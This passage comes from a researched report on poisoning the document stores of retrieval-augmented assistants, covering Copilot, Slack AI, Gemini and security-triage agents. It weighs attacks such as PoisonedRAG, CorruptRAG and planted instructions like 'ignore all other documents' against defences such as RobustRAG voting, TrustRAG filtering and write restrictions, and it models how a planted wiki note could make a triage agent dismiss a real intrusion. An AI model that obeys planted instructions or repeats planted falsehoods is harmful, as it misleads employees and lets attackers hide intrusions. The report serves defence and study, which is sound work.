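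These rates use the same lenient scoring rule as PoisonedRAG's, so the true rates may be lower. The test used only one type of instruction, and the models ran without a commercial product's filters. It therefore gives little idea of how often a planted instruction would succeed in Copilot, but it does show that recent models vary enormously in how well they resist such instructions.

### Why a detector finds nothing in a false statement

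Suppose somebody plants a file at Dana's company that says staff delete call recordings after one year. The genuine policy has the same form but gives a different number. The planted sentence gives the model no instruction, so Prompt Shields has nothing to detect. Spotlighting doesn't help either, because the model can repeat the false number without following any instruction.

CorruptRAG's texts claim that other sources are out of date. A classifier could learn to recognize such claims, but it would also flag genuine notices that replace a company's old rules.

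Some researchers have instead looked for unnatural wording by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared genuine and planted texts and found that their perplexity scores overlapped considerably. This is to be expected, since language models write many of the planted texts.

### Letting each passage answer separately

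If nothing in a passage shows that it was planted, an assistant can still compare it with the other passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In its basic form, the model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. Suppose the search normally returns five passages for Dana's question. The top three give 90 days, and the other two don't mention a period. Planted passages rank first and push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones:

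| Retrieved set | Votes for 90 days | Votes for one year | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted passage, four genuine | 3 | 1 | 1 | 90 days |
| Three planted passages, two genuine | 2 | 3 | 0 | One year |

The vote comes with a guarantee. Let $v_1$ be the number of genuine passages left in the set that support the leading answer, $v_2$ the number that support the runner-up, and $k'$ the number of planted passages. The attacker can't change the result if

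$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

because each planted passage adds at most one vote to the runner-up. With one planted passage, the lead among the genuine ones is 3, which is more than 1. With three, it is 2, which is less than 3. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, including orders. An instruction to ignore all other documents has no effect on the other votes, because the model never reads the others together with it. Few other defences work against both orders and false content.

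If only the records policy gives the retention period, a single planted passage ties the vote at one each, and the guarantee fails. This may well be common, because the search returned few relevant passages for most questions in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "90 days" and "the company keeps them for 90 days" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords. Another combines the model's predictions from each passage word by word.

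Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. For two small open models, they could guarantee a correct answer to about 70 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of questions with short free-text answers. On the free-text questions, the attacks they tried succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time, compared with 37 to 97 per cent without the defence. The guaranteed share is low because the guarantee must hold for every possible planted text, not just the known ones. The guaranteed share dropped to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

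Zhou and colleagues later ran RobustRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and five passages. With one planted passage, it cut PoisonedRAG's success from 73 to 27 per cent, and with three, from 97 to only 63. Without any attack, RobustRAG also reduced GPT-4o's share of correct answers on the same question set from 76 to 45 per cent, whereas Xiang and colleagues, who designed it, had reported little loss with their models. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make RobustRAG perform well. However, it should still lose some accuracy on questions that combine facts from two documents, since no single passage answers them.

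Voting also favours old information. If the legal department really extends the retention period, the first file with the new period will be outvoted by three that still give 90 days.

### Filtering out passages that look alike

An attacker who plants several passages can win the vote, but the planted passages may resemble one another. Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG therefore sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their vectors and discards a group whose members are suspiciously similar. It also checks how many words the passages in a group share, to avoid discarding good passages along with a single planted one.

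In the Natural Questions test with Llama, this filter alone cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97 to 3 per cent when three of the five passages were planted. With one planted passage, the rate fell only from 73 to 50 per cent, because there was no other planted passage for it to resemble. The filter therefore works best when planted passages are the majority, which is when voting fails, but it is weak against a single planted email.

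*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a newer filter based on groups of similar passages, and acknowledges the same weakness when the search returns only a few planted passages. It also warns that genuine documents that agree closely may look like a coordinated attack. A company that repeats the retention period in several documents gives the correct answer more votes, but a filter of this kind might discard the copies.

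*Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that filters depend on recognizing planted text before the model uses it, and attackers can adapt their text to avoid recognition.

### Relying on what the model already knows

TrustRAG therefore has another stage, in which the model writes down information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and selects which to rely on. With both stages, PoisonedRAG's success rate in the same test fell to 9 per cent with one planted passage and 1 per cent with three.

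These results are impressive, but they depend on the questions. Even when all five passages were planted, the assistant answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly, and those answers can only have come from the model's memory. GPT-4o answered 76 per cent of the Natural Questions correctly both with and without retrieval. A model with no memory of Dana's company couldn't correct a false retention period this way. It might even discount the genuine policy if its memory contains a different period from other companies.

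In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, TrustRAG generally reduced attacks, while the detection methods were largely ineffective. But TrustRAG often made the assistant less accurate than an unprotected one that had not been attacked, in most of those cases by more than 20 per cent. According to its logs, the filter often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were genuine. The model can still answer public trivia questions from memory, but an employee asking about internal company matters would get no answer or a guess.

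Zhurekbay and colleagues compared several defences against single planted documents. The figures below are success rates for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, again averaged over three question sets:

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V4-flash | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 77% | 52% | 77% |
| Prompt that tells the model to be sceptical (InstructRAG) | 24% | 29% | 14% | 72% |
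| Filter for similar passages plus memory (TrustRAG) | 72% | 61% | 36% | 72% |
| Separate answers (RobustRAG) | 22% | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| Reconciling passages with memory (AstuteRAG) | 6% | 65% | 49% | 51% |

RobustRAG was the only defence that worked well on all four models. AstuteRAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but did little to stop it on DeepSeek-V4-flash. The sceptical prompt, by far the cheapest of the four defences, helped every model except the small Mistral. The table doesn't show how many questions the assistants still answered correctly, so a defence that made them refuse every question would look perfect.

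TrustRAG's poor result calls for some caution. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, PoisonedRAG succeeded against TrustRAG 47 per cent of the time in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, but 9 per cent in the original TrustRAG study. That study reported 50 per cent with the filter alone, so Zhurekbay and colleagues may not have run the memory stage, or it may not have worked in their setup.

*RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on a damaged knowledge base and found that how accurately they answered from their own knowledge, without retrieval, didn't reliably predict how they coped with false passages. Moderate contradictions could do more damage than obvious ones. An attacker who wants Dana to believe a false retention period might therefore do better with 120 days than with ten years.

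### Weighting passages by source

An assistant could use what a company knows about its documents beyond their text, such as who saved a file and where, to give more weight to passages from reliable sources. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) applies this kind of weighting to web search, using signals such as a page's rank, and claims provable guarantees under certain assumptions.

Search rank is a reasonable signal if the search engine favours trustworthy sites. It would be a bad one for an assistant that ranks passages by similarity alone, because a planted passage that repeats the question will probably come first. Xiang and colleagues leave ranks and dates out of their method because attackers can manipulate both.

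*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead assigns a hand-set reliability weight to each type of source. The test had only 120 documents and ten questions, and the method did worse than ordinary ranking on two of the questions. The method was bound to have some success against the planted documents because they were labelled as unreliable source types. The study didn't test an attacker who misrepresents the source.

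Source types would help more against some of the attacks on Copilot than against others. A rule that a supplier's bank details may come only from the finance system would exclude Zenity's planted email, however persuasive its text. Source types wouldn't separate Eve's report from Alice's, since both are sales reports from the same division on the same drive.

The assistant could also improve voting by grouping passages by author before counting votes. An attacker with one account would then have only one vote, however long the planted file was.

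### What a citation lets the user check

Microsoft tells Copilot users elsewhere to review citations, but its 2025 article doesn't list them among its defences. A user who opens the cited file can check that it exists and supports the answer, and can usually see who wrote it and when. But she can't see whether the assistant found, or ignored, another file that contradicts it.

The most natural way for Dana to check the answer is to follow its link. If the link leads to the planted file, she will find the same retention period there and seem to have two sources that agree, although the assistant copied its answer from the file. She may end up more confident than if she hadn't looked. The link in Zenity's demonstration led to a genuine file, so it was easier to see through.

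Checking a document's author would be more useful than checking its wording. Dana might notice that the file about call recordings comes from somebody in sales rather than the records department. But a new employee might not know which department is responsible, and nobody will check who wrote the source for every answer. Developers could make the check easier by showing the source's author and location beside the answer, and by having the assistant report when other retrieved passages disagree.

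### Controlling who can write

These defences all act after the planted document is in the index, while write restrictions act earlier. If the assistant answers questions about company rules only from a folder that the records department controls, Eve can't plant a false retention period there, whether as an instruction or as a plain statement. Against someone without write access to the folder, this is as close to a guarantee as a defence against false content can get. It doesn't protect against a dishonest member of the records department or an attacker who takes over one of their accounts.

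The drawback is that the assistant can't search reports, chats and emails that no department has approved, and much of Copilot's value comes from finding answers there. A company could limit the assistant to the restricted folder when a wrong answer would do serious harm, and let it search everything for other questions, provided it tells the user which kind of source it used.

Companies can also have someone review documents before the system indexes them. A reviewer who knows the subject might compare a false retention period with the current policy and catch an error that a classifier would pass. One who only scans for suspicious wording would miss it for the same reason as the classifier. Review delays genuine updates. It also has to cover edits as well as new files, or an attacker could get a harmless document approved and then change it.

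Voting works only when there are few planted passages, and write restrictions help by reducing the number of people who can add them. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of planted passages at the search stage before applying their method. Neither restrictions nor review suits a mailbox, which has to accept text from strangers, so the company can only decide which questions the assistant may answer from email.

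## What the demonstrations share and how strong each one is

The product demonstrations required very little access. An employee's account was enough for some and an email address for others, and in nearly every case the attacker planted only one text. In the table below, "both" means false content combined with an embedded instruction. The last four rows are laboratory experiments in which the researchers controlled what the database or the retrieved set contained. The table leaves out the tests on security assistants because in most of them the attacker's text was in the evidence rather than in stored files.

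| System and date | Access needed | Planted texts | Type | Competing document in view? | Trials | Outcome | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, next chief executive, August 2024 | Account in the same directory | 1 | False content | None known | 1 shown | False name given | None reported |
| Copilot, emojis instead of bank details, August 2024 | Account in the same directory | 1 | Instruction | Yes | 1 shown | Failed | None reported |
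| Copilot, false sales report, August 2024 | Employee's account | 1 | False content | Yes | Not stated | Failed: both reports given | None published |
| Copilot, same report with an order, August 2024 | Employee's account | 1 | Both | Very probably | Not stated | Only the false report given | None published |
| Copilot, false bank details, August 2024 | Email address | 1 | Both | Probably | Not stated | False account number given | Said it was investigating |
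| Slack AI, API key, August 2024 | Account in the workspace | 1 | Instruction | Yes | 1 shown | Error message and link instead of the key | Called it intended, then announced a patch |
| Copilot, EchoLeak, January 2025 | Email address | 1 | Instruction | No rival answer | Not stated | Data leaked | Patched in May 2025 |
| Gemini, false bank details, August 2025 | Email address | Apparently 1 | Both | Unknown | Not stated | False details given | Says it has fixed this type of issue |
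| Copilot, email summaries, January 2026 | Email address | 1 | Both | No | Not stated | False alert added | Reproduced it, patched by March 2026 |
| PoisonedRAG, February 2024 | Write access | 5 | False content | Seldom | 100 questions per set | 91–99% with the default model | No product involved |
| PoisonedRAG, one of five retrieved passages planted | Write access | 1 | False content | Not recorded | 100 questions per set | 44–54% | No product involved |
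| CorruptRAG with five correct texts added, April 2025 | Write access and the correct answer | 1 | False content | Probably in most cases | 100 questions per set | 72–81% | No product involved |
| AuthChain, 2025 | Write access | 1 | False content | Not recorded | 100 questions per set | 78–87%, averaged over six models | No product involved |

### When the attacker needed an instruction

Only one product test, Eve's first sales report, set plain false content against a genuine document that answered the same question, and the false content failed. The false claim about the chief executive succeeded, but nothing contradicted it. In all three product tests where the assistant withheld a genuine answer that it had, or probably had, the planted text contained an instruction. An instruction wasn't always enough. Copilot gave the real bank details instead of the emojis the planted file asked for,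 although that file may never have reached the model.

PoisonedRAG's five planted passages worked without an instruction because they displaced nearly everything else from the retrieved results. When only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the success rate fell to about half.

CorruptRAG doesn't fit this pattern. Its single text contains no instruction, yet it usually beat correct texts by claiming that they were out of date. Eve's failure therefore doesn't prove that false content needs an instruction to override a competing document. It shows that a plain forgery wasn't enough in Copilot in 2024. (Copilot was also free to report both versions, whereas the laboratory assistants had to give one short answer.)

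The missing experiment is to give Copilot a version of Eve's report that claims to replace Alice's but contains no instruction. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested a similar claim only together with an instruction. Until someone tests the claim alone, we can't tell whether defenses against embedded instructions would have protected Bob.

### One success and ninety-seven successes

Zenity Labs showed Copilot naming the wrong chief executive once. That proves the error can happen, but a single case is almost useless for estimating how often it would happen if a hundred employees asked.

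An exact 95 per cent interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Suppose an attack succeeds x times in n independent attempts. The lower end of the interval is the success rate p at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{j=x}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.025$$

The upper end is the rate at which a result this poor or poorer would be equally unlikely. With one success in one attempt, the left side of the equation is p, so the lower end is 2.5 per cent. The upper end is 100 per cent because no attempt failed.

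| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 2.5–100% |
| 10 in 10 | 69–100% |
| 48 in 100 (PoisonedRAG, one of five passages planted, Natural Questions) | 38–58% |
| 62 in 100 (PoisonedRAG in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Natural Questions) | 52–72% |
| 97 in 100 (PoisonedRAG, five planted passages, Natural Questions) | 91–99% |

Zenity's result would have been far more informative if the attack had also succeeded on nine repeat attempts, which take a few minutes because each one only involves asking Copilot the same question again.

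Even a lower limit of 2.5 per cent is too high if the researchers kept changing the planted text until something worked. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. A single success after an unknown number of attempts therefore shows only that the rate isn't zero. Zenity Labs claims that its final emoji instruction works consistently, and it may well, but to show this the researchers would have to fix the wording and then count successes in a new series of attempts.

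An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. If 100 employees each had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of receiving a false account number, the chance that at least one of them received it would be 92 per cent.

ConfusedPilot gives no success rates, but some of its tests must have been run more than once, because the timings for deleted material come with margins of 2 to 6 seconds. Five readings is a good guess, since five readings in whole seconds could produce exactly these averages and margins. The timings for the three attacks that used instructions have no margins and may be single readings.

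### What the intervals leave out

These intervals account for chance but not for differences between experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 of 100 Natural Questions, although planted passages made up 96 per cent of the retrieved set, the same share as in the original study. The intervals for 62 and 97 successes are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The model, the prompt or some other part of the setup probably caused it.

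Randomness in the model's answers seems to matter much less. Zou and colleagues repeated their tests with the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, raised from 0.1 to 1. With the default model, the success rates on the three question sets went from 97, 99 and 91 per cent to 97, 97 and 90 per cent.

The 100 questions were also about public facts, so the interval of 91 to 99 per cent applies to similar questions in a similar setup and not to questions about Dana's company.

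Publicity for the attacks sometimes gives the number of exposed systems, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of success. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found hundreds of Salesforce customers' systems with the kind of automation that its attack on Einstein exploits. That count doesn't show how many of those systems the attack would work on.

### Who ran the tests

Most of the researchers who attacked commercial products work for security companies. Zenity, PromptArmor, Aim Security and Permiso all gain attention from a successful attack, and Zenity lists poisoned documents among the threats on its product page for Copilot. ConfusedPilot comes from a university, but one of its authors runs a data-security company. PoisonedRAG comes from Pennsylvania State University and the Illinois Institute of Technology.

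A commercial motive is more likely to affect which results get published than to produce fake ones. If a company tries twenty attacks and publishes the three that worked, each report can be accurate, but readers see three successes out of three. Academics have a similar incentive, because a new attack is easier to publish if it beats earlier ones. CorruptRAG and AuthChain each beat earlier attacks in their inventors' own tests.

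The companies that make the assistants have the opposite interest, so their admissions are especially good evidence. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak and reproduced Permiso's finding, and Slack announced a patch that appears to match PromptArmor's report. However, all three cases involved leaked data or malicious links. Microsoft hasn't publicly confirmed Eve's second report or Zenity's bank details demonstration, the two in which Copilot seems to have replaced a genuine answer with a false one.

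### What others have reproduced

PoisonedRAG is the best supported of these demonstrations. Its code is public, and at least five other groups have since run the attack. All found that it works, though their success rates differ considerably. *RevPRAG* (2024), which looks for signs of poisoning in a model's internal activity, also uses several published attacks as test cases. PoisonedRAG doesn't depend on GPT-4 to write the false passages. When Zou and colleagues used a small LLaMA-2 model instead, the black-box attack still succeeded 79 to 96 per cent of the time.

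Zenity's false chief executive demonstration is in effect a small reproduction of PoisonedRAG in a commercial product. Zenity Labs gave its text-writing model almost exactly the instructions used in PoisonedRAG, including the letter V for the length limit, and Jane's file also began with the target question. One success is weak evidence of how often the attack works, but it shows that the laboratory method can work in Copilot when no genuine document gives a different answer.

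CorruptRAG has also worked for independent researchers, but less often. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, it succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time with every model tested, including GPT-4o. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured an average success rate of 46 per cent with GPT-4o across the same three question sets.

They used only questions that the assistant answered correctly before the attack, which makes success harder. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the original assistant would have answered 30 of 100 questions wrongly even without the attack, and the attack succeeded on all 30. An overall rate of 84 per cent would still require 54 successes on the other 70 questions, or 77 per cent.

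No outside group appears to have published a repeat of ConfusedPilot or of the demonstration with the false bank details. ConfusedPilot would be easy to repeat, since the paper prints both sales reports, but Copilot has changed since 2024. Microsoft said in 2026 that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. It didn't name the cases, so we can't tell whether these two are among them.

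### Attempts outside research

The attacks in the table have no known victims. This is only mildly reassuring, because an employee who receives a false answer may never learn that it is false, and the answer may not cite the planted text.

Companies have, however, tried to influence other people's assistants in a different way, using prompts meant to bias what the assistants remember. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that it had found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies during a 60-day review of links to AI services in email traffic. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one was a security vendor. According to Microsoft, all were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminals.

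The prompts were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in its memory, which carries over between conversations, it may favour the company weeks later.

The assistant has to retrieve a planted document again for each question, and genuine passages may be retrieved instead. A saved memory doesn't have to be selected over other passages, and it could affect questions on many subjects. The instruction also arrives as if the user had typed it, so marking retrieved text as untrusted wouldn't help. But the user has to click the link, and can later find the entry in the assistant's settings and delete it.

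Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rates, though it says that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. The count probably misses many attempts, because it covers links in emails, and most people would come across such buttons on websites. Microsoft also has mixed interests, since it sells the security software that its post recommends for finding these links, but makes one of the assistants they target.

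The finding shows that ordinary businesses will try to manipulate assistants once the tools are free and easy to use. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made software whose makers advertise it as a way to get cited more often in AI answers. The finding doesn't show that anyone has planted a false document in a company's files, which usually requires more access and would be much harder to present as marketing.

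The two methods could also work together. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in documents and emails can alter an assistant's memory too, although all the examples it found used links. If a planted document did this, the assistant would have to read it only once for it to affect later answers, even after somebody deleted the file.

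## How far the results carry over to security triage

Assistants for security teams read some of the same kinds of text as Copilot, such as wiki pages, old tickets and colleagues' notes. They do so because whether an alert matters depends heavily on the organization and on how its analysts have judged similar alerts before, according to *REFINE* (2026), which presents a method for automating triage. A 2 a.m. login may be routine for a contractor at Dana's company but an intrusion at another.

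Nobody seems to have measured how a false note affects triage verdicts, so the best available guide is how the products handle internal text, which varies a great deal from product to product.

### How Elastic's assistant uses internal notes

Elastic sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks, and has described how its own security team uses it to triage alerts. When a detection rule raises an alert, the system fetches the rule's investigation guide, which contains instructions from the engineers who wrote the rule. It also looks up the user in the personnel system, for instance to see whether they are about to leave the company. Finally, it collects the cases that analysts closed in the last 30 days after the same rule fired, along with their reasons for closing them.

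One model then looks for patterns in the closed cases, using a prompt that says an analyst's verdict and closing summary "should be seen as the truth". Another model, prompted to treat the investigation guide as its "primary instructions", searches the logs and reaches a verdict. A third writes a summary, which the analyst can read in Slack before closing the case with one click.

Elastic reports that its verdicts went from 60 to 92 per cent correct once the models received this context, with no change of model. Internal text evidently has a large influence on the verdict, which is what an attacker would want. The 92 per cent figure is less certain, because Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case, and the analyst may already have read the verdict. The one-click button is labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", so an analyst who clicks it without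 checking probably raises the score.

Elastic also claims that injected text can't override the pattern-finding model's behaviour, because that model has no tools. Having no tools limits what the model can do, but it still reads the comments on old cases, and a false comment could change the conclusions it passes to the model that reaches the verdict.

### Notes that the assistant is supposed to follow

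RoyChowdhury and colleagues pointed out that genuine documents often contain instructions. Such documents are among the most important inputs in triage. *Modular Security Expertise* (mluwork and Dye, 2026), a post on Google's security forum, describes writing a security team's procedures as text files for models such as Claude and Gemini to use. *Triage alerts with agents using SOPs in Confluence*, a template from the automation company Tines, has one agent find the right procedure in Confluence, a wiki program, and a second agent carry out the steps.

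An embedded instruction would look normal in a runbook. Because the assistant has to follow runbooks, its safety depends on who can edit them.

A false note that some activity is harmless would also look normal, because security teams write genuine notes like it to avoid investigating the same nightly job every night. Swimlane's *A Guide to Orchestrating End-to-End Investigations with AI* advises customers to build a knowledge base from old tickets and from analysts' notes on why they labelled alerts benign. Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst*, the manual for another triage assistant, explains how to add facts that apply only in certain situations, with an optional expiry date.

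### Who can write where the assistant reads

An intruder who sets off alerts in a company's network often controls an employee's account, so he may start with the same access as Eve. That access wouldn't be enough to plant a document in Elastic's own security team, where detection engineers write the guides and analysts write the closing notes. Datadog requires a special permission to set up its assistant, and presumably to add knowledge to it.

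Microsoft has a triage agent that can turn analysts' feedback into stored "lessons", so far only for alerts about emails. An analyst needs at least the same permissions as the agent to teach it. The system records who gave the feedback, checks whether it conflicts with earlier feedback, and lets an administrator reject it. The conflict check wouldn't catch a false lesson on a subject that no earlier lesson covers. The check could also delay the correction, because a true lesson added later would conflict with the false one.

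Google's triage agent seems to read very little internal text. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it uses log searches, threat intelligence, records of which program started which, and case details such as tags and priority. The documentation mentions no company wiki, so a false page there would have no obvious way to reach the agent.

Other designs are more exposed. The Tines template relies on Confluence, which many companies let most of their staff edit. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* describes an older assistant that could draw on material from Slack, Jira, Teams, GitHub and email. Only people with a special privilege could change the entries that affected everyone, but if one of those entries copied a Slack channel, anyone who could post in the channel could add text to it. Elastic's *Use AI Assistant's Knowledge Base to improve response quality* suggested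 importing threat-hunting instructions from a GitHub repository, where anyone with permission to edit the repository could have changed them. Elastic has since deprecated this assistant, and its replacement doesn't use the old entries.

Datadog is also previewing a feature that automatically saves useful details from runbooks, Slack conversations and earlier repairs. It is for technical faults rather than security alerts, but a similar feature in triage would let people influence verdicts even if they don't have permission to edit the assistant's knowledge.

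An intruder might also get text into the case history without an account on the security team. Elastic's pattern-finding model takes in the AI summaries of old cases as well as the analysts' comments. If a summary repeats an excuse that the intruder typed into a command, the model may then process the excuse as part of the company's own records. This has not been tested in published work.

### Finding the note for an alert

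Eve could guess what Bob would ask the assistant. In security triage, the question comes from an alert that the intruder doesn't write, so it may be harder to guess. A wrong guess would probably make the attack fail, because PoisonedRAG's planted passages worked on rephrased versions of the target question but not on different questions.

The attacker knows the names of the machine and the account he is using, and the alert will probably contain both. Such names are rare words, so a search that matches keywords as well as meaning should find a planted note that mentions them. He is less likely to know which detection rule will fire, unless the company uses published rules.

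Some assistants don't rank passages by similarity. Elastic fetches the investigation guide by the rule's identifier, so an altered guide would appear whenever the assistant investigates an alert from that rule, and only then. The attacker wouldn't need to outrank genuine passages. Datadog applies its organization-wide instructions to every investigation. Microsoft's Security Copilot, which analysts question directly, can search a company's wikis and procedures, but Microsoft tells analysts to name the source in their prompt. A false note in one of those sources may do nothing unless an analyst asks for that source.

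The intruder also has little time to plant the note. Google's agent starts five minutes after an alert by default and takes about a minute on average, so the note would usually have to be in place beforehand.

### What the logs can contradict

The best reason to expect the attacks to work less well in triage is that the assistant can check the logs. These are part of the telemetry, the records that machines and networks produce automatically, and a planted note can't change them. Copilot, by contrast, had only two sales reports to compare and nothing else to show which was true.

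A planted note that calls an intruder's activity harmless usually explains the telemetry without contradicting it. If an account contacted 200 machines in ten minutes and a note calls this an approved scan, the note is consistent with the logs. Only the details might reveal the intruder, so the assistant has to check for discrepancies. For example, the connections may have come from a laptop when the real scanner runs on a particular server.

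Current assistants may not investigate alerts thoroughly enough. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs and had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. They compared five common ways of organizing the model's work. With each one, the model missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, even without any planted notes.

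The model missed attacks most often when its searches found nothing. Using ReAct, in which the model reads each result before choosing its next search, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when no search returned any records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the model often closed the alert anyway. Alerts that are hard to investigate might also produce both empty searches and wrong verdicts. The model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so other models and attacks could give quite different results.

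Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has investigated thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attacks and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. The system used only telemetry. If it could also read internal notes, this rule might make a planted note more useful to an attacker, because a record of approval looks like positive evidence that the activity was harmless.

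Experiments on code review come closest to testing a false label against evidence the model can see. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that describing vulnerable code as secure reduced the share of files flagged by 6.9 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5 and by 93.5 points with GPT-4o mini. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites another study in which all eight models were susceptible to cues such as a "marked SAFE" label. It also cites a study of 100 samples that found no significant effect of misleading comments on frontier models.

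The choice of model matters a great deal. A false note could have more influence in triage than in code review, because the flaw is in the code itself, while the logs may not record whether anyone approved a scan.

### Dismissals that nobody reviews

If the assistant only advises, the intruder also has to get past an analyst. Datadog's assistant recommends classifying an alert as benign or suspicious. Splunk tells analysts that its agent never changes any fields on their behalf, but explains on the same page how an administrator can let the agent close alerts it considers benign. Google's agent returns a verdict and a confidence score, which can determine what an automated workflow does next, according to Google's *Agentic Automation*.

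Microsoft's triage agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the ones it judges to be real for an analyst. This saves time, since most alerts are harmless. But an intruder wants the agent to judge a real attack to be a false alarm, and analysts don't routinely review that verdict.

Human review may help less than one would hope. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's agent with 167 professional analysts, who each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. For one malicious email in each set, Bono changed the agent's correct verdict to "harmless" and attached a plausible reason. Analysts who saw this false verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in a control group that worked without the agent.

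The analysts' trust in the agent's "not malicious" verdicts was reasonable, not simply careless, because Bono had told them that about 95 per cent of those verdicts were correct. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also cleared more of the emails that really were harmless, 86 per cent against 65 per cent in the control group. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, they were about as likely as the control group to accept the email.

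Bono concludes that having analysts review the alerts the agent has judged harmless brings little benefit. That may well be right for ordinary mistakes, but it is less convincing if an intruder can cause a mistake on purpose, because an average accuracy of 95 per cent doesn't apply to an alert the intruder has prepared for.

An analyst would learn more by asking the account's owner whether there was a scan than by opening the planted note, which would only support the verdict. Elastic's summary format helps because it has a field for what to look at or whom to ask.

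### A service account and an approved scan

Suppose the backup software at Dana's company uses a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. An intruder takes over the account and uses it to contact hundreds of machines, which sets off an alert. He has already placed a note on the company wiki that describes this activity as an approved network scan, although the backup software has never run a scan.

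For the note to hide the intrusion, the assistant has to retrieve it and then dismiss the alert, and no analyst may correct the mistake. Call these events R, D and N. The chance that all three happen is

$$P(R)\times P(D\mid R)\times P(N\mid R,D)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier events, because an analyst may be less likely to question a dismissal that comes with a documented reason.

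Multiplying invented values of 0.6 for retrieval, 0.5 for dismissal and 0.7 for a lack of effective review gives 0.21. The 0.7 is at least plausible. If analysts reviewed half of the dismissals and missed 46 per cent of the wrong ones among them, as in Bono's trial, 73 per cent of all wrong dismissals would go uncorrected.

Changing one condition can matter more than improving the model:

| Change | Retrieval | Dismissal | No effective review | Result |
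|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21% |
| The assistant closes alerts itself, without review | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 30% |
| The assistant checks which machine the scan came from | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Only a few people can edit the notes it reads | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2% |

In the last row, 0.05 includes the chance that the intruder can plant the note at all.

The 21 per cent also overstates what the note achieves, because the assistant would have dismissed some of these alerts anyway. Suppose it dismisses 20 per cent of them when it doesn't see the note. The intrusion then goes unnoticed 14 per cent of the time if there is no note, and about 27 per cent of the time if the intruder plants one:

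$$(0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.2)\times0.7\approx0.27$$

The note adds about 13 percentage points.

### Five alerts from one intrusion

An intrusion often sets off several alerts, and one escalation may be enough to expose it. If an intrusion raises five alerts and the company dismisses each with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it dismisses all five about 3 per cent of the time:

$$0.5^5\approx0.03$$

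If the assistant has a 0.9 probability of being wrong about each alert, the figure rises to about 59 per cent. Extra alerts therefore protect very well against an assistant that is wrong half the time, but much less well against one that is nearly always wrong.

These calculations assume that mistakes on different alerts are independent. One note that fits all five alerts breaks this assumption. If the note misleads the assistant on one alert, it will probably do so on the others, since the note and the model are the same. In the extreme case, the assistant dismisses either all five alerts or none. The chance of losing all five then equals the chance of losing one, so it rises from 3 per cent to 50, or from 59 per cent to 90.

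A partial link is more realistic. Suppose the assistant accepts the note in half of all intrusions and then dismisses each alert with probability 0.9. In the other half, it dismisses each with probability 0.1. The average for a single alert is still 0.5, but the chance of losing all five is

$$0.5\times0.9^5+0.5\times0.1^5\approx0.30$$

This is nearly ten times the figure for independent mistakes, although the assistant is no less accurate on a typical alert.

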